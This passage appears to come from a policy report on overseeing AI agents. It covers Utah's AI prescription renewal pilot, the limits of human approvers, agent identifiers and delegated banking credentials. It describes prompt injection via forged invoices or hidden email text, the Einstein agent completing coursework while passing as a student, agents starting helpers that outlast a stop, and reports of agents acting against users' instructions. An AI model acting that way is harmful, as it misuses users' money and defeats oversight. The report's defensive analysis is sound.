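| Renew a blood thinner | Possibly fatal | Until the patient takes it | Physician approves, with current test results |
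| Move a due date | Usually small | Usually | On the loop, with a notice to the teacher |
| Post a final grade | Large for some students | Until the transcript goes out | Teacher approves each grade |

Every tool needs light oversight for some actions and close oversight for others. A deployer that sets one level for a whole tool will therefore either waste reviewers' time on hay fever tablets or review blood thinners too lightly. The right level also depends on the tool's permissions. Paying the electricity bill is low-risk only while the assistant cannot add payees, because that restriction limits the harm from a forged invoice.

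In banking, the customer is usually the person who approves a payment. Customers know whether they owe the money, but they know much less than the bank about current frauds. Their approval is useful, but the bank still has to monitor payments itself.

### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

A real version of the renewal tool, from the start-up Doctronic, has been operating in Utah since around the start of 2026. Its AI interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented it as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in medical decisions about renewals.

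A 2024 state law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to relax specific rules while a company tests a product under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a contract signed in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Under it, the state's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful practice when Doctronic's AI authorises a prescription renewal within the agreed limits. The division also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, so a clinician's name on a prescription does not prove that a human made the decision.

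The agreement waives no federal law, and patients keep their right to sue. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that both federal and state law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. This signal protects Doctronic much less than FDA clearance would, because the agency could change its mind.

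#### Which drugs, and what the AI can see

The signed list contains 192 drugs, including antihistamines, blood pressure tablets, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

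The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The same memorandum proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposes current laboratory values, screening questions about bleeding before every refill, and regular visits to a physician. The Office wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. The original plan applied the same review schedule to a vitamin and a blood thinner, so these changes bring the pilot closer to grading oversight by consequence.

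A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

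Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings or notes from a recent hospital stay. The Office considered requiring either access to the patient's full record or a free telehealth visit. It decided against this partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a visit, and that it note the reason when they decline. The Office also conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is all the pilot covers.

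#### Three phases of review

The agreement counts patients. It does not require a separate run of reviewed renewals for each drug or category of drugs.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | In the loop |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | On the loop if a physician can still cancel in time, otherwise an audit |
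| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Audit by sample |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that review will drop to a 10% sample of decisions in phase two. The signed agreement requires review of every decision in that phase, though the Office's director can amend the plan in writing. The plan lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark.

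Physicians were approving every renewal in January, even though Fortune (2026) described the system that month as prescribing with no doctor required. They were still doing so in August.

#### The licensing board objects

On 20 April, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

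The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, that Doctronic had to show consistent safety before leaving phase one, and that the Office could modify or cancel the pilot at any time. Their main reason was that a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision, so they considered the pilot to be already operating safely at the standard of care. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

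*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, criticized the thin evidence from before the launch and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. It also warned that patients might lose a reason to see a doctor, because physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups. Doctronic's proposal cited a study in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those cases were urgent-care consultations, not renewals. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

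#### The five-month results

The two reported agreement rates, 91% and 97%, both come from the state's data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the 91% rate, and Fierce Healthcare explains how the two are related.

Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28 to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations (91%). In the other six or seven, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in about 70 of the 72 cases (97%). Of the 28 escalations, physicians thought about 19 were right and nine were overcautious.

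The 91% agreement rate from the first review is the better figure to use. A second physician examined only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, nobody checked it again. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on information the AI had gathered.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the licensing board report that the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. This is encouraging, because it suggests that many of the disagreements were matters of judgement. But it does not show that the renewals were safe, since two physicians and an AI can all miss failing kidneys if none has seen a blood test.

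The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as posing from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the Office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

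The state has since responded to some of its critics. Its slides list an independent evaluation, stronger requirements on health records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide. Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor TechTarget quotes from the JAMA Health Forum commentary, is on the state's list of advisers. The Office has also set up a joint working group with the licensing board.

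The pilot was still in phase one in August. The agreement ran for 12 months from signing, so it ended in October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension allowed, of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 9 October that Utah now had pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. According to the state's slides, about 40 more proposals await evaluation. Vetting that many carefully will also take a lot of clinicians' time.

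### What 250 patients can show

Suppose physicians review one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. Finding no serious errors in phase one would therefore be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 12 per thousand renewals.

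If phase two produced no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would fall considerably, to about 0.24% after 1,250 patients. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

These limits describe the average renewal across all the drugs, including vitamins and antihistamines. With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, many drugs will have had one patient or none. If five patients took a particular blood thinner and all five renewals were fine, the true error rate for that drug could still be as high as 45%. It is surely much lower, but that judgment comes from general medical knowledge, not the pilot's data. The first patients may also differ from later ones, because people choose to take part.

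Sampling makes rare errors harder to find. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals happens about ten times in 10,000. If physicians review a random 10%, they will see one of the ten on average, with about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing none. With a 5% sample, the agreement's lower limit, they would see such an error about once in every 20,000 renewals. These figures assume that physicians recognise the error when they review it.

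Doctronic may also learn of a problem with a renewal from pharmacists' questions, patients' complaints, or the automated checks it runs on every conversation. Pharmacists are probably good at spotting a dangerous combination of drugs but have little chance of noticing that a patient's kidney function has declined. The company could also make better use of its physicians' time by having them review most renewals of the riskiest drugs and only a few of the rest, for the same amount of work as a random 10% sample.

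### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. They will therefore cover the course assistant if it evaluates students' work, and probably the renewal tool if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. They will not cover the bill-paying assistant.

Article 14 applies to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

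- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. A provider could comply with a human on the loop if that suits the risk. For an agent, the hardest requirement to meet may be stopping in a safe state. If a teacher stops the course assistant while it is moving a deadline, half the class may have the new date and half the old one. The provider would have to make the assistant either finish the change or reverse it before stopping.

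Under Article 26, deployers such as schools must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

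Article 26 does not mention time. A school could argue that it has complied if it trains a teacher, gives her the authority to change any grade and then hands her 150 proposed grades on the last afternoon of term. The required "support" might include enough hours to do the job, but no court has ruled on this. The Act also does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Providers only have to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and awareness may not help much.

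### How well people catch AI errors

In several experiments, researchers have deliberately given professionals wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

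Training in AI does not seem to stop doctors from relying too much on its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. All diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, against 85% for the other group.

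The errors were fairly common in both experiments, but they would be rare in a clinic that uses a good tool, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

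A better tool can make patients safer even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If 10 in 100 recommendations are bad and the reviewer misses 16% of them, 1.6 reach patients. If only one in 100 is bad and the reviewer misses 30%, 0.3 reach patients. The tool makes a tenth as many bad recommendations, and about a fifth as many reach patients. However, the reviewer prevents fewer errors than before, and a clinic that assumes its physicians still catch 84% of them will underestimate how many reach patients.

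None of these experiments had people approve a long queue of routine actions, so the exact percentages will not carry over to prescription renewals. The Utah figures show how often physicians agreed with the AI, but not what share of its errors they caught, because nobody knows how many of its recommendations were wrong. A deployer could estimate that share by planting a few known errors in the queue and blocking them from taking effect. Airports already test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

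### Does a human approver make an agent safe?

When Utah refused to suspend the pilot, it argued in effect that a physician approves every renewal and the programme is therefore safe. Any deployer with an approval button could say the same. The argument depends on several premises:

1. Every action that could do harm reaches the approver before it takes effect.
2. The approver can see what is wrong with a bad action.
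3. The approver pays enough attention to notice it.
4. The approver is free to refuse.
5. If each action is acceptable alone, the whole series is acceptable.

Deployers have the most control over whether every harmful action reaches the approver, and can, for instance, require the physician's own signature. But an approver sees only what the agent proposes to do. If the software wrongly turns a patient away, the patient may go without tablets for a week, and no renewal will appear in anyone's queue. Utah's plan partly addresses this problem by requiring the AI to escalate clinical doubts to a physician. However, if the AI cannot match the name on the bottle to the patient, it only offers an email address for technical support.

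Approvers often cannot see errors because they rely on the agent's own account of the case. If the AI never asked about a recent hospital stay, its summary will omit the stay and still look complete. A physician who can open the patient's full record has an independent source, which is a strong argument for the stricter health-records rule that Utah rejected. The Office replied that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. But it also proposed blood tests for some of the drugs still on the list, which weakens that reply.

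Experiments on automation bias suggest that approvers don't pay enough attention. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cited research on this bias in its letter to the Office about the pilot. Deployers can limit the damage by shortening queues, planting errors to test approvers, and forbidding anyone to approve a request faster than they could read it. These measures all make approval slower and more expensive, so a deployer under pressure would probably drop them first.

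A reviewer's freedom to refuse depends partly on who pays them. Utah's reviewers work for Doctronic, which wants to show that its software can renew prescriptions safely. They asked for more information in 9% of the recommended cases, so they did not simply approve everything. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more after seeing which escalations were overcautious. Someone with no stake in the approval rate should check any decision to do this, and the state's independent evaluation could do so.

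A series of actions can do harm even when each one is acceptable on its own. A bank customer might approve six reasonable payments in a week and then have no money for rent. The licensing board has a similar worry about patients who stay on outdated treatment for years, since each 90-day renewal may look fine. An approver who sees one item at a time will miss the cumulative harm. Doctronic's plan limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, and a spending limit on the bank assistant would work similarly.

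An approver therefore reduces the risk, but few deployers have measured by how much. The best reply to all these objections is that ordinary care has the same weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that many clinics already process renewals in queues, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states may issue some refills from dispensing records alone. If so, a supervised AI that asks every patient about side effects might well do better than a tired physician with a stack of requests. But the Office also acknowledges that there is limited precise national data on how thorough these reviews are. Until someone also measures the error rate of ordinary renewals, the pilot can show how often physicians agree with the AI but not whether its patients are safer.

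## How an agent shows who it is and what it may do

A clinic can supervise its renewal tool because it chose the software, knows when it is running and can switch it off. It has none of these advantages with a patient's personal agent. Banks and colleges are in the same position. A personal agent often logs in with its user's own password, so it looks like the user to the institution.

To decide how to treat such a visitor, an institution needs to answer four questions:

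1. Is this an agent or a person?
2. Which agent is it?
3. For whom does it act?
4. What has that person allowed it to do?

A password helps answer only the third question, and even then the institution has to assume that nobody stole it. A customer who shares her password so that an agent can check one balance also allows it to do everything she can do herself.

### Student agents in learning platforms

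Einstein, an agent that appeared in early 2026, could complete entire online courses. Its marketing said it had its own computer and would log in to Canvas every day, watch the lectures, write the papers, join the discussions and submit the homework, even while the student slept. David Wiley had already demonstrated this kind of quiz-taking, and Einstein made it a product for students who want credit without doing the coursework.

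Canvas receives much the same information from an agent as from a student: a valid login, requests for pages, and answers with the time of each. If the agent works in the student's own browser, it also uses her device and internet address. An agent on a company's servers is easier to notice because its requests come from a data centre, but so do requests from many students who use a virtual private network. Instructure, which makes Canvas, has acknowledged that it cannot fully block agents that run on a student's own device.

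Colleges can look for unusual behaviour instead. Canvas can show a teacher when a student started a quiz, how long the student spent on it and, for some quizzes, whether the student left the page. These records would expose an agent that answers twenty questions in forty seconds, but not one that waits a plausible time between answers. Some colleges require a locked-down browser, which stops students from opening other programs during an exam. This makes it harder to use an agent on the same computer, but doesn't prevent students from using one for essays and discussion posts outside exams.

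Even a good detector would flag many innocent students. Suppose agents take 500 of a college's 10,000 quiz attempts, and the detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the attempts by students. It would flag 450 attempts by agents and 190 by students, so about 30% of the flags would be wrong. A college could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to talk to a student, but not as proof of cheating.

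Education also differs from banking in what a person can delegate. A bank customer may generally ask someone else to pay her electricity bill, because the bill gets paid either way. A quiz is supposed to show what the student knows, so her permission doesn't entitle an agent to take it for her. Even if Einstein had identified itself as an agent and proved that the student had sent it, a college would still have good reason to refuse it. The same college might welcome an agent that collects due dates or downloads the week's readings.

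Identification is therefore most useful to a college for the agents it wants to allow. It will do little to stop cheating, because a student who wants to cheat will choose an agent that doesn't identify itself.

### Banks' limits on outside agents

Banks have more experience than colleges at detecting impostors, but two industry leaders say banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). These controls typically compare a login with the customer's usual device, location and habits. A legitimate agent may therefore look like a thief, and relaxing the controls for agents would also help thieves.

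Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant, in September 2026, and within weeks several of the largest US banks restricted outside agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that some agents had phoned banks' call centres and that some appeared to be acting independently of their users' instructions.

The evidence for this last claim is weak. It comes from unnamed people, who also told Mills that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Those banks can't easily know whether an agent has disobeyed its user, either. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The number of blocked agents at the brokerage Charles Schwab seems small so far. PYMNTS reports that the firm blocks Muse dozens of times a week, and Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes Schwab's chief executive as saying of the daily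 count of blocked agents that "it's not many".

Some banks that restrict AI agents are waiting for better tools, while others mainly want a person to approve each payment (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

| Institution | Position in October 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Keeps outside agents out until its own protective tools are ready | Albu |
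| Citigroup | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions; allows read-only sharing through certain providers | Albu |
| Bank of America | Limits access to deposits while it works out who is liable; wants a person to approve money leaving an account | Albu |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents | Mills |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Dunya News |

Banks have also put pressure on customers. Bank of America emailed them asking them not to share their login details with AI assistants, according to *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026). *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo introduced terms on 24 November that make customers responsible for their agents' mistakes. How far such terms can be enforced is a question of liability.

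Smaller banks, by contrast, are giving agents access to accounts. Yang notes in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that what an agent can do for a customer now depends heavily on the customer's choice of bank.

A bank that bans AI agents can block only the ones it recognises, the same weakness a college's detector has. Agents that openly identify themselves are the easiest to block, so a ban without an alternative favours agents that pass for people. Read-only access, which budgeting programs such as Quicken already have, is a partial alternative. It lets an agent warn a customer about an overdue bill but not pay it.

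### Identifiers and the information attached to them

An agent identifier is a credential or label that shows that an agent is acting, which agent it is and whom it is acting for. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers as one of three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper compares identifiers to watermarks, the hidden marks that some AI companies put in generated text and images. Unlike a watermark, which covers only the content itself, an identifier can accompany everything an agent does, including a request to a bank.

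An agent's name alone is of limited use to a bank, which also wants to know whom to call when something goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an identifier that holds other information, which comes from two sources.

The first is identity binding, which connects the agent to a legally recognised person or company. Someone checks that party's identity and then links it to the agent or its actions. The authors compare this to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. As with a licence plate, the name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, such as for a lawsuit, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible.

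The second is certification, in which an organization vouches for claims about the agent and can later withdraw its support. A certificate might list the agent's tools, the data it collects and how much autonomy it has. A college could admit a study assistant certified as able to read a course page but lacking any tool for submitting work. The college would have to trust the issuer, and no issuer is yet well established.

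#### Identifying one running copy

The same product may be running for a million customers at once, and each copy has its own user, history, memory and set of tools. Chan and colleagues call each copy an agent instance and compare it to a running computer program, which has its own process number even if ten copies are open.

A useful identifier for an agent would name its provider, product version and instance. If a forged invoice hijacks one customer's bill-paying agent, the bank can use the instance identifier to stop that copy alone. If the bank knew only the product, it would have to either block every customer who uses it or leave the hijacked copy running. When the provider releases a faulty update, the bank needs the provider and version to block every affected copy.

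An agent may also start other agents to do parts of its work. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues warn that there are no methods to determine when an agent has done this, and that stopping the main agent may not stop its helpers. If a bank gives each helper its own identifier, linked to the agent that started it, the bank could stop the whole group at once. This only works if the agent reports its helpers, or can't give them access to the bank's systems without reporting them.

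#### From a label to proof

Anyone can write a trusted agent's name on a request to a bank. To make the name credible, the agent can digitally sign each request with a private key, which is a secret number. The bank can use a matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one. An impostor who copies the agent's name, or even a whole signed message, can't sign a new request without the private key. Each request also includes a time and a unique number, so the bank can reject one it has already received.

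### Permission with limits

Delegated authority is the permission a person or institution gives an agent, including its limits on scope, amount and time. Signing in to one website with an account from another works similarly. The user logs in on the account provider's page and approves a request, and the provider gives the website a token, a string of characters that allows certain actions for a set time. The website never receives the password. Most such systems follow a standard called OAuth.

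An ordinary token often gives an agent that pays bills broad permissions, such as "make payments". The bank can narrow these by specifying the allowed payees, maximum amounts and an end date. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can also generally use it, so the bank can tie the token to the agent's private key, which means a thief would have to steal both.

Since 2022, Britain's largest banks have had to support variable recurring payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts. The customer approves a maximum for each payment and each period, and an authorised company can then move varying amounts within those limits without asking again. This shows that banks can enforce such limits at scale, although the system was not designed for AI agents.

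A good credential names both the customer and the agent, so the bank's records show that an agent paid a bill on the customer's behalf. A shared password would hide this. If the agent passes part of the task to another agent, it should be able to pass on only some of its own authority. For example, an agent that can pay three companies might let a second agent pay one of them, but it could not let the second agent pay a fourth company.

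Such a credential still leaves some legal questions open. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone technically authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority was valid. For example, an employee might connect an agent to a company account that she can access but has no right to spend from. A payment the agent made from that account would be improper even though every signature was correct.

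Their remedy is a registry that ties each agent to at least one identified legal person, along with machine-readable legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. They think organisations should admit only registered agents. This is their own design, and they list its governance and its testing in practice among the open questions. A bank can make progress without all of it, because it already knows who its customer is and could require the certificate to give the legal name of the agent's provider.

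### Standards in 2025 and 2026

These schemes depend on wide adoption because, as Chan and colleagues note, an identifier is useful only if the other party can recognise it. A provider won't build a separate identifier for each of several thousand banks and colleges, so standards bodies and large companies have begun to work on shared ones.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in to websites, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. It found that existing methods can handle agents within a single organisation but work less well when agents cross organisations or pass tasks to one another. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards and asked for comments on how to identify and authorise agents.

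The payment networks acted sooner, because shops had to decide whether to let agents buy things. Mastercard and Visa both announced programmes for agent payments in April 2025. That October, Visa added a protocol in which agents sign their requests, so that shops can tell them from malicious bots. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, records a customer's instructions in signed "mandates" that the other parties to a payment can check. These schemes mainly cover purchases from shops. They don't settle whether a bank such as JPMorgan Chase should let an agent into a customer's current account, and a learning platform such as Canvas can't use a card network to recognise a student's agent.

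The tools for use within an organisation are more developed. Blycha and colleagues describe an increasingly capable set, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for identifying agents and managing what they can access. A bank can use such tools for its own bill-paying assistant, but an outside agent is harder to manage. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain why in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. They distinguish three settings by how much governance the parties share. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent, and in the second, several organisations follow agreed rules. The third is an open environment, where no central authority governs the agents and most controls are beyond any single organisation's reach.

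A college that encounters Einstein is in an open environment, where it can't inspect the agent and has no contract with its provider. A shop that accepts a card network's signed agents can rely on agreed rules. The practical purpose of identity standards is to bring more dealings under such rules. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

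### One payment, step by step

Suppose a customer wants an outside agent to pay her household bills, and her bank has adopted a scheme of this kind. No large bank is known to run this exact version, but each part uses established techniques.

1. **The provider registers.** The company that makes the agent proves its legal identity to a certifier that the bank trusts. The certifier checks the product and issues a certificate.
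2. **The customer gives permission.** The agent sends her to the bank's own website, where she logs in as usual. The bank shows her what the agent is asking for and lets her change it. She allows payments to three companies, up to $200 each and $600 a month in total, for six months.
3. **The bank issues a credential.** It records these limits and gives the agent a token tied to the private key of her particular instance. The agent never sees her password.
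4. **A bill arrives.** The electricity company asks for $143. The agent prepares a payment with the payee, amount and date, signs it and sends it to the bank with the token.
5. **The bank checks the agent.** It confirms that the signature matches the instance, that the certificate is still valid and that the customer hasn't withdrawn her permission.
6. **The bank checks the payment.** The electricity company is on the list, $143 is below $200, and the month's total stays below $600. The bank also runs its normal fraud checks.
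7. **The bank pays, asks or refuses.** This payment goes through, and the bank notes which agent made it. If the bill had been $240, the bank could have asked the customer to approve it herself.

Setting the limits on the bank's website is safer than setting them in a chat with the agent, which might misunderstand her or follow a hidden instruction in an email and ask for more than she intended.

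The scheme blocks some attacks and limits the loss from others. If a forged invoice leads the agent to try to send money to a new account, the bank refuses because the payee isn't on the list. If hidden text leads the agent to pay the real electricity company $199 instead of $143, the payment goes through, because the bank checks whether the agent may make the payment but doesn't know whether the bill is right. Still, the customer can lose at most $600 a month, and only to companies she knows and can ask for a refund. If she had shared her password instead, her whole balance would have been at risk.

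### Objections

#### Dishonest agents will not identify themselves

Identification can help services deal with unmarked agents, even though a thief's software has no reason to carry an identifier, and neither does Einstein. Chan and colleagues describe agent channels, which separate agents' traffic from everything else that reaches a service. At the moment, software that reaches a bank through the channel meant for customers might belong to either a thief or a busy parent. Once most legitimate agents use their own channel, the bank has better grounds for treating such software as suspicious.

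A separate channel for agents has to be worth using, however. If a bank gives agents read-only access while its customers want their bills paid, some customers will go on sharing passwords. Banks that refuse all outside payments are therefore likely to make agents harder to detect. A separate channel helps colleges less, because a student who wants help cheating can't get it there. Supervised exams, oral questions and work done in class will probably do more to protect grades than any agent identifier.

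#### Thieves can steal identifiers

A criminal who obtains an agent's private key and token can pose as that agent. Prompt injection may be a worse problem, because an attacker can change what the agent does with its key without having to steal it. The agent's requests still carry a valid signature, which proves which agent sent them but not that the customer wanted them.

Short expiry dates, narrow limits and quick withdrawal all reduce the damage if a delegated credential is misused. A password has none of these protections, and many people use the same one in several places. Delegated credentials are therefore much safer than the existing practice of giving agents passwords. But a successful scheme might encourage people to give agents more power than they would have before, which would offset some of the gain in safety.

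#### Identifiers can become a tracking system

If an agent shows the same identifier at a bank, a clinic and a college, anyone who obtains all three sets of records can link a customer's debts to her prescriptions and grades. Chan and colleagues raised privacy as a concern when they proposed identifiers in 2024, and called for more work on the drawbacks before anyone adopted identifiers.

An agent could present a different identifier to each institution, so that their records don't match, and reveal only what each one needs. A bank has to know whose account it is, but a public discussion board may need only an assurance that a real person is responsible. An intermediary that can link all the identifiers would be as useful to hackers and overreaching governments as to courts. It is probably safest for each institution to keep its own record of which person an agent acts for, as banks and colleges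 already do for passwords.

#### Gatekeepers may keep out rivals

Besides security, banks have a financial reason to exclude agents. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. An agent could move a household's spare cash from a checking account, which pays 0.1% on average in the US, to an account that pays between 3.3% and 5%. A family with $10,000 would then earn at least $330 a year instead of $10.

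The banks are also building competing products. According to PYMNTS, JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, its own service for moving spare cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. Schwab's chief executive told reporters that the firm blocks agents because it wants "control over authentication and the experience". Controlling authentication is a security reason, but controlling the experience sounds more like a commercial one.

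The security concerns may still be genuine. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. A rapid outflow of deposits could also harm the wider financial system as well as bank profits. But a bank shouldn't be the only judge of which rivals are safe. It would be better to require banks to publish their security conditions and admit any agent that meets them, including one that recommends another bank. Britain has already gone some way towards this by requiring its largest banks to let authorised companies move cash between a customer's accounts. Certifiers need similar rules, because otherwise the largest AI companies could help write requirements that only they can afford to meet.

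#### Some disabled people may depend on agents

For someone who can't see a screen or use a mouse, an agent may be the most practical way to pay a bill or take a course. A blanket ban on agents would shut these users out and could conflict with laws that require reasonable accommodations. Detectors could also mistake people who use a screen reader or voice control for agents, because they may move through a page in ways that resemble software. These users could make up a disproportionate share of the 190 innocent attempts in the earlier example.

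If agents had identifiers, a college's disability office could approve a particular agent for a student, and the platform would let it in without telling the teacher why. The permission could allow the agent to read questions aloud and enter the answers the student dictates, but not to write answers itself. Canvas can't detect where an answer came from, so the college would have to rely on the agent's certificate to show that it keeps to this limit, or have the student sit important exams with a human assistant.

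### Duties for each sector

In finance, regulators could require banks to give agents access without the customer's password, with limits that the customer sets and can withdraw. The agent's provider would have to identify its product, sign its requests and stop collecting passwords. Britain would need few new arrangements, because a company whose agent initiates payments already needs the FCA's authorisation, and banks could check providers against the regulator's public register. American regulators have no such single list for AI agents, so they would have to create one or recognise private certifiers.

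In education, colleges should first state what a student may hand to an agent for each kind of task, because a platform company can't enforce a rule that doesn't exist. Colleges could then ask the platform for a separate agent login with permissions for each activity, so that an agent could read due dates but not open a quiz. Providers of general-purpose agents should identify their agents to any learning platform the agents enter. Sellers of agents like Einstein won't volunteer to do this, so legislators would have to deal with them directly. England already makes it an offence to sell essay-writing services to students, and Parliament could clarify that the ban covers software that completes coursework.

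In health care, US rules already require certified record systems to let patients get their information through an app of their choice, using a standard interface. Many hospitals also let a parent or carer use a patient's portal under a separate login. Regulators could ask the makers of record systems to extend this access to agents that request appointments or prescription renewals, with the agent named on each request.

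Clinics should also have a duty to ask whether a person or an agent is answering their health questions, and to have the patient personally confirm anything that affects a prescription. Doctronic's system in Utah relies partly on patients' answers to such questions. If a patient's agent answers them from old emails, the clinic may receive a complete and plausible interview in which the patient took no part.

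## What incident reports show and what records to keep

Suppose a clinic discovers that a patient's agent answered the clinic's health questions months earlier. The clinic can find out where the agent got its answers, and which prescriptions relied on them, only if somebody kept records. The best-documented agent incidents so far come from AI companies, largely because they store transcripts of their models' work and can search them.

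### Five incidents

#### A false homicide tip

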